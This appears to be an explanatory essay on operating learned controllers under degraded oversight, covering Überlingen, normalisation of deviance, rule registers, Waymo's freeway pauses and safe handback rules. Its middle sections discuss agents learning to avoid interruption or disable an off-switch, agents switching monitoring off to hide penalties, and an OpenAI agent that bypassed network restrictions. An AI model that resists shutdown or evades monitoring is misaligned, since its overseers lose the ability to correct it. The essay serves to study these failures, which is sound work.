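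**A tested rollback** means that staff have returned a patched machine to the old version and timed how long it took. Each car should keep the old version on board, because the network may be down when staff need to restore it. At Cloudflare the rollback took a minute to spread, but staff began it 21 minutes after declaring the incident. An automatic rollback tied to the stop signal could have saved most of those 21 minutes.

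Restoring the old software leaves the machine in its current physical situation. A car may be in the middle of a junction, or a server room may already be at 31 °C. The backup controller should therefore bring the machine to a safe state before the old version takes over.

Operators of a plant with one controller can phase in a patch by limiting its authority, since they have no fleet on which to try it on 1 per cent first. The new version could run in shadow mode for a day, then control one chiller out of five, with a tight clamp on how far it may move the setting. It would take over the other chillers, one at a time, only if that works.

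## Operating and learning while the temporary rule is in force

People may have to run the controller under a temporary rule for hours or months. They have more to watch, because most compensating measures give somebody extra tasks. They also follow procedures they rarely use, and may not know exactly which protections are off. If the controller keeps learning during this period, it learns from conditions that are supposed to end soon.

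### The Überlingen collision

All the human difficulties occurred together in Zurich's air traffic control centre on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

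Technicians were changing the airspace sectors in Zurich's computers that night, so the radar ran in a fallback mode. To compensate, controllers had to keep aircraft at least 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5. The controller on duty knew this, but he didn't know that the fallback mode had also switched off the visual alert for aircraft on conflicting courses. Nothing on his screen showed that the alert was off.

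Other forms of oversight disappeared within half an hour (times are in UTC).

| What was missing | From | What might have replaced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift supervisor | About 21:00 | The night controllers, who took over some of the supervisor's tasks |
| Second controller | About 21:15 | A phone call to the lounge where he was resting |
| Visual conflict alert | 21:18 at the latest | A warning from the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe |
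| Direct phone lines | After 21:23 | A backup phone system, which was faulty |

A delayed Airbus then needed guidance to a regional airport. The controller handled it from a second workstation with its own radio frequency, and moved back and forth between the two workstations. Meanwhile, the jet and the Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet. The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before they collided. Karlsruhe's system raised an alert 128 seconds before the collision, and controllers there tried eleven times to phone Zurich without success.

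Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance equipment on the two aircraft advised the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Russian crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

The combined losses were much worse than each would have been alone. Karlsruhe's alert could have replaced Zurich's if the phones had worked. Three additional colleagues were in the control room, including a manager assigned to support the controller, but the controller didn't know why they were there. The memorandum announcing the fallback mode didn't explain what the mode lacked or mention the phones. Neither night controller had read the written instructions. The company's safety unit didn't know about the work, so it never assessed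 the risk.

BFU lists as causes the controller's late instruction, the Russian crew's decision to follow it, contradictory rules about the onboard equipment, and management's tolerance of single-controller nights for years. It does not list the fallback mode as a cause and says the mode is not inherently unsafe. If two controllers had been at the desks, the technical work would probably have been only a nuisance.

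Contradictory rules are a problem for learned controllers too. If a remote assistant tells a car to go and its onboard monitor signals it to stop, the temporary rule has to specify which takes priority. After the collision, BFU recommended that pilots follow the onboard equipment even when an air traffic controller instructs otherwise, unless following it is too dangerous.

### Degraded modes in rail and air accidents

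In *A Comparison of the Role of Degraded Modes of Operation*, Johnson and Shea (2007) define a degraded mode as one in which technology fails to deliver the service that staff and managers expect. Staff develop workarounds, which over time become a culture of "making do". These show how flexible people are, but Johnson and Shea argue that the workarounds also undermine safety. They examine four accidents in rail and air traffic management to try to identify why teams keep safety-critical systems running when key parts are out of action, for example during routine maintenance.

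Namahn's *Chris Johnson*, an article on Johnson's work, describes cases from both industries that resemble parts of the Zurich story. Before the Southall rail crash in England in 1997, drivers had not been trained to drive without the automatic warning system. At Glenbrook in Australia in 1999, pressure to run trains on time contributed to lapses. Before a runway collision in Paris, controllers had to piece together the traffic from two radar systems. In both industries, staff kept the service going in a mode for which they were badly prepared.

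Johnson adds in *Degraded Modes of Operations in Software Engineering* that software failures force staff to improvise solutions that no risk assessment supports. Flixborough fits this pattern, although the improvised solution there was a pipe and not a response to a software failure.

Accident studies can't show how dangerous degraded modes are, because they leave out the shifts when people worked in a degraded mode without an accident. Suppose 30 per cent of a control centre's accidents happen in degraded modes. An hour in a degraded mode is almost four times as dangerous as a normal hour if the centre spends 10 per cent of its time in them, but no more dangerous if it spends 30 per cent. An operator should therefore record how long each degraded mode lasts, even when nothing goes wrong.

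### Rules that are safe alone but not together

Two sensible temporary rules can combine to create a hazard. Suppose one rule limits robotaxis to 30 km/h inside a blackout area, and another closes a street that floods. The closure diverts robotaxis onto a fast road inside the blackout area, where driving at 30 km/h is dangerous. Nobody designed this combination, and reviewers who approved each rule separately would not have seen the hazard.

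With n rules and patches in force, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could clash. Eight make 28 pairs, which take seven hours to check at 15 minutes a pair. The work is manageable if people check each one as it is added, since the eighth has to be checked only against the other seven, which takes under two hours.

Checking rules in pairs still misses conflicts that arise only when three rules combine, and eight rules form 56 groups of three. In Zurich, the missing alert, the dead phone lines and the resting colleague were much more dangerous together than any two of them would have been. A company could therefore also limit how many rules may be in force at once and restrict the controller's operation when the number of rules reaches that limit.

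A *register of active rules*, a shared list of every fault, temporary rule and patch now in effect, makes these checks quicker. Each rule already has its own written form, so the register needs only enough detail to show where entries overlap. Here is an invented example.

| Entry | What it removes or limits | What it relies on | Ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackout rule | Most confirmations at dark signals; speed above 30 km/h | The shift engineer | 22:00 |
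| Flood closure | One low-lying street | A detour on a fast road | When the street is dry |
| Failed rear cameras on 12 cars | Reversing without help | Remote assistants | After repair |
| Remote desk at its backup site | Half the remote assistants | The blackout rule, which reduces requests | Tomorrow morning |

A program can compare the second and third columns and flag the pairs that share something. Here, the cars with failed cameras need the assistants, but the move to the backup site has removed them. The last row also depends on the first, because when the blackout rule expires at 22:00, the requests return to a desk with half its staff. A rule can therefore create an unplanned mode as easily when it ends as when it starts.

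The register is useless if it is kept where Zurich's memorandum was. Each workstation should display the current mode and the missing protections, and the outgoing shift should go through the list aloud with the incoming one. The BFU similarly recommended that the controller's workstation show when the conflict alert is unavailable.

### How deviation comes to seem normal

Zurich used to schedule three air traffic controllers at night, so that two could work while the third took a break. During quiet hours, the breaks grew longer by unofficial custom. When staff shortages reduced the shift to two, the custom continued, which left one controller working alone. Managers knew about the practice, and no written procedure covered it.

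People depart from a rule, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes the new standard, which they then depart from too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

Quiet nights are weak evidence that working alone is safe, however. Suppose it raises the risk of an accident a hundredfold, from one in a million per night to one in 10,000. There would be about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a thousand nights, nearly three years, without an accident, and the staff would understandably feel confident.

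Smaller events give an earlier warning. Aircraft had twice come too close while a Zurich controller was working a sector alone during the day, a practice that did have written conditions. Swiss authorities raised concerns, and the centre replied that the practice was common internationally. The operator of a learned controller could count how often a compensating measure catches a problem. If the engineer watching over the blackout rule intervenes five times a night, the rule works only because of her, and a record of "no accidents" would not show that.

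### Learning from interrupted work

The controller, too, can adapt to a temporary rule, sometimes in a way that outlasts it. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, works out when this happens. Its example is a warehouse robot that learns from rewards, earning 1.0 for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is working outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing.

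Outdoor work now yields an average reward of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for staying inside. The robot learns to stay inside, although its owner never wanted the interruptions to change the job. It would make the same choice whenever people interrupted more than 40 per cent of its outdoor work.

A learner might also find a way to prevent the interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one in which the agent earns the highest reward by stepping on a button that disables its off-switch.

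Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour and not as part of its surroundings. It then matters how the learning algorithm calculates the value of an action. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, two classic algorithms move this estimate towards different targets:

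- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the value of the *best* next action.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action *actually taken*.

We can leave out the factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Going outside earns no reward in itself, but once the robot is outside, carrying a box earns 1.0 and shutting down earns 0. Q-learning therefore values going outside at 1.0, however often people interrupt. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns in its average and values going outside at 0.5, so the robot chooses indoor work. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by calculating Sarsa's target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

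This works only if the data record the shutdown as the robot's action. If the log instead records "carry a box" with a reward of 0 on rainy days, Q-learning also values carrying boxes at 0.5. The log for a controller with a safety filter or a backup therefore has to contain the command that reached the machine, not just the one the learner proposed.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruptions would prevent that exploration, so in the theory the robot can ignore a share of them that falls towards zero over time. One permitted schedule lets it ignore up to 1/ln(t) of interruptions at step t, which is still about 7 per cent after a million steps.

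No operator should accept an emergency stop that fails 7 per cent of the time. It is better to have a stop that always works and to give the learner its missing experience from a simulator or normal operation, even though the proof may then no longer apply. The result also shows only that the bias disappears eventually, which is of little use when the rule lasts two weeks.

Many modern controllers use neither algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safe in this sense. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes policy gradient, a common method of this kind, as unsafe by default but sometimes fixable, like Sarsa. The theory also covers an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, though nobody could build one.

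Deleting the interrupted periods seems simpler. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that this can work for several agents that learn independently, if they can detect interruptions and remove the affected observations. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that deletion is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose cars approach standing water 100 times and assistants stop the 30 that were about to drive into deep water. The remaining 70 crossings all went well, so driving through water would always look safe in the pruned data.

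Another idea is to stop learning during the interruption. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that if this ends the learning trial, the agent still collects less reward in that trial and can learn to value whatever keeps it running. The paper proposes feeding the interrupted agent inputs from a simulation, where it keeps working and earning rewards while a person controls the real machine. This requires a good simulator, which the hotel cooling project showed is hard to build even for valves and room temperatures.

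### Learning when feedback is missing

Degraded oversight can also remove feedback. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, even though the spill is just as bad.

The standard model for trial-and-error learning is the Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action, sees a reward and moves to a new state. Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is at home, its own actions, such as asking for feedback, and its own rewards, such as a penalty for asking. The environment produces a reward at every step, but the agent sees either a number or the symbol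 ⊥, meaning "not observed". The agent still aims to maximise the true total, including the rewards it can't see.

Treating an unobserved reward (⊥) as zero misleads the learner. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and 2 in the other, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C totals 0, so it is the better choice. But if the agent can choose at each step whether to be monitored, it can skip monitoring on the −10 leg and request it on the other. The trip between A and B then appears to total 2, which makes it look better than the trip between B and C.

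Parisi and colleagues tested this in a grid of nine squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and penalties of 10 for stepping on certain squares and 0.2 for each monitored step. The learner that read ⊥ as zero walked across the penalty squares with monitoring off. Another learner discarded every step where the reward was ⊥. It kept monitoring on all the time, and in a version where a button switched monitoring on and off, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off. Both learners behaved this way in all 100 runs.

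A better method is to learn a *reward model*, which estimates the missing rewards from the monitored steps. It leads to the best policy if the environment is finite, the agent can keep exploring all of it, every reward is observable at least sometimes, and the monitor never reports a false reward. A drifting sensor breaks the last condition. Observing every reward at least sometimes is also hard in practice, because people tend to supervise some places and hours much more than others.

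Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) covers exploration when the agent must first take an unprofitable action, such as pushing a button to switch monitoring on. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) allows for rewards that the agent can never observe. Its method converges to a minimax-optimal policy, one that does as well as possible if the unknown rewards are as bad as they could be. The paper also gives the first bound on how well the learner performs after a limited amount of data.

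*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaced the tables of the earlier work with neural networks. A simulated robot waters eight plants in a 10 × 10 grid, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. Treating missing rewards as zero, or ignoring the steps where they were missing, could still lead to poor policies. With a reward model, the robot could apply what it had learned under supervision to places where nobody supervised it. It came close to the best possible result in some environments that are unsolvable without this generalisation.

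The same ability can go wrong. A robot that has learned to water ordinary plants might assume that an unsupervised cactus needs just as much water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling therefore train several reward models and choose a policy that does well under the most pessimistic ones. Suppose eight of ten models predict a reward of 1 for an action and two predict −2. An ordinary learner would act because the average is 0.4, but a learner that uses only the two lowest predictions would not.

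These are all small simulated worlds, but the warning about zeros also applies to real plants, because operators often measure success by the absence of complaints or alarms. If a hotel's front desk closes at midnight and the cooling controller treats "no complaints" as satisfied guests, it can learn that hot bedrooms at night carry no penalty. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake when they took silent alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

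### Freezing or adapting

The simplest policy is to freeze the controller while the rule is in force, so that it keeps behaving the way people had tested and had in mind when they approved the rule. Otherwise, every nightly update is in effect an unreviewed patch on top of the rules already in the register.

Freezing also keeps a short emergency from affecting the controller long afterwards. If a controller retrains each night on the last 60 days of data, one week under a temporary rule makes up 12 per cent of that data, and some of it remains for almost two months after the rule ends.

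The case for letting the controller adapt is that the machine may have changed. After a fire destroys a chiller, a frozen controller keeps choosing settings for the plant as it was before the fire. The damage could last for months, and the frozen controller might perform worse every day than one that had learned from a week of new data.

Whether to freeze the controller or let it adapt depends mostly on what has changed and whether the feedback still works. If only the oversight has changed, the controller has nothing new to learn about the plant and its feedback may be wrong, so it should stay frozen. If the plant has changed and the feedback is reliable, adapting is worth considering. If the plant has changed and the feedback is unreliable, neither option is good, and the backup controller should take over or the operator should narrow the operating conditions further.

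Even when adapting makes sense, the controller in charge shouldn't learn while it is running the plant. A copy can train on the new data in shadow mode while the frozen version stays in control, then go through the same tests and gradual release as any other retraining patch. If a chiller is destroyed, engineers may not need to retrain at all, because they can correct the plant's capacity by hand in the limits outside the learned part. There seems to be no published trial comparing freezing with adapting during a real emergency, so this advice rests on reasoning.

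### Labelling data from the emergency

The operator should keep the data from the emergency, whether or not the controller learns from them now, because such data are rare. Each record needs a few extra fields as labels, since without them nobody can later separate the actions the controller selected from those the rule forced on it.

| Label | Example | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, faults and patches in effect | Room limit raised to 34 °C | Learning that 34 °C is normally acceptable |
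| Command proposed and command carried out | 20 per cent cooling proposed, 30 per cent carried out | Crediting the learner with the filter's action |
| Who or what chose the command | Safety filter | Treating forced actions as preferences |
| Status of the reward | Not observed | Reading a missing reward as zero |
| Source of each reading | Estimated from earlier days | Training on invented measurements |

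The first label should come automatically from the register, but each machine should record when a rule takes effect on board, because cars receive a new rule at different times. A car in a tunnel may follow the old rule for several minutes after the control room has switched.

With these labels, engineers can use different parts of the data for different purposes. Suppose the server room ran at 33 °C for an hour. The measurements show how fast the room warms and how the chillers respond at that temperature, regardless of who gave the commands, so engineers can use them to improve the model of the plant. But they provide little evidence about which temperature the controller should aim for, and should stay out of the training data for that choice.

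Engineers should also keep some of the emergency data out of all training, because they make good test cases for the next version of the controller. Records without a reward can still help to predict how the plant behaves, but any reward that a model fills in later needs to be labeled as an estimate, or the next model will be trained on estimates as if they were measurements.

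## Returning to normal operation

Waymo took its cars off freeways twice in the spring of 2026, and its first return lasted less than a month. Its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones on six occasions on 11 and 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a company safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put operational mitigations in place, including improved awareness of closures and response to them.

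On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

### Comparing Waymo's exit criteria

Waymo could meet the April criterion by completing a list of tasks. These tasks suited the Phoenix events, because a car that misses a closure sign can still stay out of the closed area if its operator has put the closure on its map. They suited the Bay Area events less well. Those cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard, and mapping a closure may not stop a car from swerving between cones to avoid a hazard.

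The May criterion was better because it required Waymo to find out why the cars had entered the lanes. The new software recognises construction zones more reliably, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Slowing down is sensible because it limits the harm when the software recognises a zone late.

In the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised only better performance in and around construction zones. The July version describes the changes, but neither version gives a test result or a score that the software had to reach for the problem to count as "addressed". Waymo may have had such a threshold internally. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the company used simulation and testing during the break.

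The gradual return partly made up for this. Passengers could ride on freeways again from 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*), 34 days after the first cars went back. The service restarted in Phoenix, with San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami to follow.

In November, however, Waymo cars were again driving into closed freeway lanes, and California's motor vehicle department barred the driverless cars from freeways. The second return had lasted about four and a half months. Public reports don't establish whether the November events had the same causes as those in May, so the fix may have worked for the known causes and missed others. Before lifting the ban, the department requires Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones. This is a stronger test than either of Waymo's because it concerns what the cars do and someone other than the operator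 judges the result.

A company could also write such a criterion for itself, using the same calculation as for the number of regression tests. If the old software wrongly entered one active construction zone in 200, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 600 zones without wrongly entering one. If the fleet passes 30 zones a day under close supervision, reaching 600 takes 20 days.

The criterion for returning to normal operation has to count the events that the fix is meant to prevent. At the time of the recall, federal data listed four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix-area freeways, none in a construction zone, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Yet the cars had entered construction zones there six times in April. The cars in Phoenix would therefore have met a criterion of "no reported incidents in construction zones" before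 the software was fixed.

Federal follow-up has a similar gap. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, but reports of this kind mainly count repaired vehicles. Every driverless Waymo car had the new software by 29 June, so the reports could show a complete recall for five years even if cars kept entering closed lanes.

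### Two pauses at OpenAI

AI companies have to make the same decision about agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on computers. OpenAI described one pause after it had ended and announced in advance the conditions for ending another.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, covers the earlier pause. The company had stopped internal access to a model that works alone for long periods. Before restoring limited access, it took four steps:

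- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model further, partly to remember instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of running sessions and more control over them.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it chose these exit criteria when the pause began. This matters because a company that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can always pick ones it has already met.

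The replay is useful evidence, but OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same action again, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. Running each situation many times would reduce this problem. OpenAI had also used observed failures to develop its safeguards, so success on past incidents is weaker evidence of how well they will handle new ones.

OpenAI stated its conditions for ending the September pause while the pause was in force. It said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it stopped all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it had confirmed that it had closed a gap in its network restrictions and had carried out more red-teaming. In red-teaming, testers attack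 a system to find its weaknesses.

The condition that repairs be validated has some force, because a company can fail to meet it. The red-teaming condition is looser, since OpenAI could meet it by running the tests, whatever they found. The tests found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company says it fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had made the fixes and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. A stricter condition would have required another round of red-teaming after the last repair that found no serious weaknesses.

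OpenAI set the conditions for resuming training and also judged whether it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in a separate pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

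| | Earlier pause (described in July) | September pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction | No internal access to one long-running model | No other training, evaluation or tool use for the most capable models |
| Basis for ending it | New tests, further training, a session monitor and a replay of past failures | Validation of the repair and more red-teaming |
| Status | Limited internal access restored; no serious circumvention seen by 20 July | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October; the affected model stays out of training |

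Neither pause has become a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on 24 November that OpenAI had not announced a general suspension of releases. The company had postponed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and had released two newer ones on 17 November.

### The cost of a hasty return

Staying in a degraded mode also costs something, so an operator needs to know how much waiting is worth. Suppose the backup controller of a cooling plant wastes $50 of electricity an hour, and returning to the learned controller while the fault is still present causes an outage that costs $20,000. The engineers put the chance that the fault remains at 30 per cent, and each hour of clean tests halves it. After n hours the expected total cost is

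50n + 0.3 × 20,000 / 2ⁿ

| Hours of testing before the return | Cost of running the backup | Expected cost of an outage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 | $100 | $1,500 | $1,600 |
| 6 | $300 | $94 | $394 |
| 24 | $1,200 | Almost nothing | $1,200 |

Waiting six hours before returning to normal operation results in the smallest loss. Returning at once results in about 15 times that loss, while waiting a full day results in only three times as much. An operator unsure of the figures should therefore lean towards waiting too long.

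The best waiting time grows slowly as the potential damage increases, because each hour of testing halves the risk. If the outage cost $20 million, the best time to return would be after 16 hours instead of 6.

This holds only if the tests can reveal the fault. If the learned controller fails on very humid days, a dry week of perfect operation leaves the chance of a fault at 30 per cent, and the operator has paid for the backup all week without learning anything about the fault. The exit criterion should require a minimum number of humid hours, real or simulated.

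### Switching back automatically

Some machines have to return to normal many times a day, too often for people to meet and approve each return. In the original Simplex architecture, a simple backup takes over from an untrusted controller, which then stays off until a person re-enables it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) extends this design to hand control back automatically, which engineers call *reverse switching*, and to retrain the learned controller while the backup runs the machine.

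The rule for the return has to be stricter than the rule for the takeover. Otherwise the learned controller could regain control in a state where its next action triggers another takeover. Phan and colleagues propose two ways to decide when to return:

- **Simulate ahead.** The decision module simulates the learned controller running the machine for the next T steps, and hands back control if no takeover would occur in that time.
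- **Require some distance.** The decision module hands back control once the machine is far enough from every state in which a takeover would occur.

They used the distance rule for a simulated rover that must reach a target among obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s and it brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m to stop. It must also stay at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, plus 0.01 m to allow for gaps between its sensors. These distances add up to 0.41 m, so when the rover is at full speed, the backup takes over if the next action would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The learned controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover can cover the extra 0.4 m in five time steps at top speed, so no takeover can occur for at least four steps.

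Phan and colleagues emphasise that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, because the decision module still checks every action and a hasty return only leads to another takeover. This depends on the decision module working. During degraded oversight, its sensor or its model of the machine may be wrong, and then nothing catches a hasty return. Operators should therefore restore and test the monitor before they return control to the learned controller.

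### Retraining during the takeover

While the backup runs the machine, the learned controller in the Neural Simplex Architecture works in shadow mode. At each step it proposes an action, and a simulator calculates where that action would have led. The controller then receives an ordinary reward, or a large penalty if the backup could not have recovered from the result. For the rover, the penalty is 20,000 points, and the reward for reaching the target is 10,000.

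The learner trains only on its own proposals, because copying the backup's actions would teach it to drive as cautiously as the backup does. In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues also tried replacing each dangerous proposal with a safe action during training. They trained two learning algorithms for a million steps each and tested the resulting controllers from 1,000 random starting positions.

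With either algorithm, the controller whose dangerous proposals had been replaced later proposed a dangerous action in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average. The controller that had received penalties never did so in 500 steps. This is probably because a learner has no data on what its mistakes lead to if somebody always corrects them. The result agrees with the rule for labelling emergency data, which requires engineers to pair each action with its own consequences.

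In the main rover experiment, Phan and colleagues trained the learned controller for five million steps, then ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting positions. The backup took over in 456 of these runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, with one retraining update per step. To measure the benefit, they ran different versions of the learned controller, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting positions.

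| Retraining updates | Runs that would have needed a takeover | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Online retraining cut dangerous runs by 92 per cent. It was also far more efficient than extending the original training, which brought less improvement even with three million additional steps. Phan and colleagues attribute this advantage to retraining's focus on situations the machine actually gets into.

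The table also suggests that control can be returned too early. After 20,000 updates the controller was only slightly safer than before, ran out of time more often, and had a slightly lower average score. Takeovers lasted about 156 steps per affected run, so the controller had usually changed very little when it regained control. Phan and colleagues write that control can return "with high confidence" that the controller won't repeat its mistakes. Their figures support this for the retraining as a whole but not for a single episode. The obstacles also stayed in the same places during training and testing, and the controller performed well but not perfectly on new layouts.

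Their other main experiment used a simulated insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained controller. The backup, which turned the pump off, took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In tests without a backup from 1,000 starting positions, the original controller reached a dangerous state every time, while the retrained one never did and scored 2.9 times as high. The paper reports 61 retraining updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers if each step under the backup brings an update.

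In this experiment, only low blood sugar counted as dangerous. A pump that stays off for hours harms the wearer in the opposite way, through ketoacidosis, so returning to normal operation too late can also be dangerous. If the backup does damage over time, the operator needs a deadline for restoring normal operation or moving to a better fallback.

The retraining also requires full knowledge of the machine's current state and a simulator that correctly predicts its next state. After an emergency, an operator may have neither. Putting a retrained controller straight back in charge would also skip the regression tests and the small first release that any other patch needs. Operators can avoid this by using the return rule with a frozen controller and retraining it separately.

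### Hysteresis and minimum dwell time

Engineers call the gap between the rover's two distances *hysteresis*. Similarly, a car whose connection slows leaves a mode at one threshold and re-enters it at another.

In the server room example, the backup takes over when a probe accurate to within 0.3 °C reads 28.2 °C. If control returned at 28.1 °C, a room at a steady 28.1 °C could produce readings from 27.8 to 28.4 °C, and noise would keep switching control between the two controllers. The gap between the takeover and return thresholds has to be wider than the 0.6 °C spread of the readings. Returning control at 26.2 °C leaves a gap of 2 °C. Ignoring probe error, the room would then take about four minutes to warm back to the takeover threshold, even if the learned controller gave the worst possible commands.

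A *minimum dwell time* requires the system to stay in a mode for at least a set period. This protects equipment such as chillers, which wear out faster if they start and stop often. It also prevents the instability that can result from switching quickly between two controllers, even when each is stable on its own. In Lu and Mo's simulation, a longer minimum dwell time for the backup also ended the oscillation.

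Control theorists worked out in the 1990s how long the dwell time has to be. After a handover, a disturbance may grow at first before the new controller brings it down. Suppose that after t minutes it is at most c·e^(−λt) times its original size, where c measures the initial growth and λ the speed of recovery. The disturbance is sure to be smaller at the next handover if c·e^(−λτ) is less than 1, so the dwell time τ must satisfy

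τ > ln(c)/λ

If disturbances can grow fourfold and λ is 0.2 per minute, the dwell time has to be about 6.9 minutes.

A safety monitor can't grant the learned controller a guaranteed stay, however, because it must be free to remove that controller at any moment. The learned controller could then add a fourfold growth and lose control before reducing it. The backup has to make up for both, so its minimum stay doubles to about 13.9 minutes. (This assumes that both controllers are stable when left alone.)

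A simple limit on the number of returns to normal operation helps against a fault that recurs every hour, whereas hysteresis and dwell times don't. For example, after three takeovers in a day, the backup could stay in control until an engineer has looked at the log.

### How many successful checks to require

After a lost connection, a series of test messages usually shows whether the system can return to normal operation. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a solar telescope in China that a large language model helps to operate. A monitor regularly tests whether the model answers. After three failures in a row, the system switches to a simpler mode, and a single successful call restores full operation. The system logs every switch and its time.

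One success is weak evidence that a connection has recovered. Let p be the chance that a check succeeds, and let Eₖ be the average number of checks needed to get k successes in a row. To reach k, the system first needs k − 1 successes in a row and then one more check. With probability 1 − p that check fails and the count starts again. This gives

Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₖ

and therefore Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/p, with E₀ = 0. If half the checks succeed, the averages for one to five successes are 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62.

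| Successes in a row required | Link that works 50% of the time | Link that works 90% of the time | Link that works 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 checks | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 62 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 18.7 | 10.6 |

Requiring five successful checks before returning to normal operation delays the return by only about four checks on a good link, but by much longer on a bad one.

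If the telescope's monitor checks the link once a minute and half of the checks fail, the same formula gives an average of 14 minutes to reach three failures in a row and 2 minutes to reach the next success. If one success is enough to return to full operation, the system would leave full operation about 90 times a day and spend 87.5 per cent of its time there, relying on the unreliable link. If five successes in a row are required, it would leave about 19 times a day and spend 18 per cent of its time in full operation.

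The telescope's rule is still defensible because returning to normal operation by mistake does little harm. Tong and colleagues keep the older rule-based control system to check every command before execution, and the worst likely result is a spoiled observation. The same rule would be hazardous for a robotaxi if it re-entered traffic 90 times a day on a failing link.

The calculation assumes that checks are independent. Real links fail in bursts, so five successes in five seconds may all come from one period when the link was working. Operators should spread the checks over a longer time than such a period typically lasts on a bad day. They should also test what they will rely on. For the language model, that means checking that its answers are sensible as well as that it responds.

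### Matching the controllers before the handover

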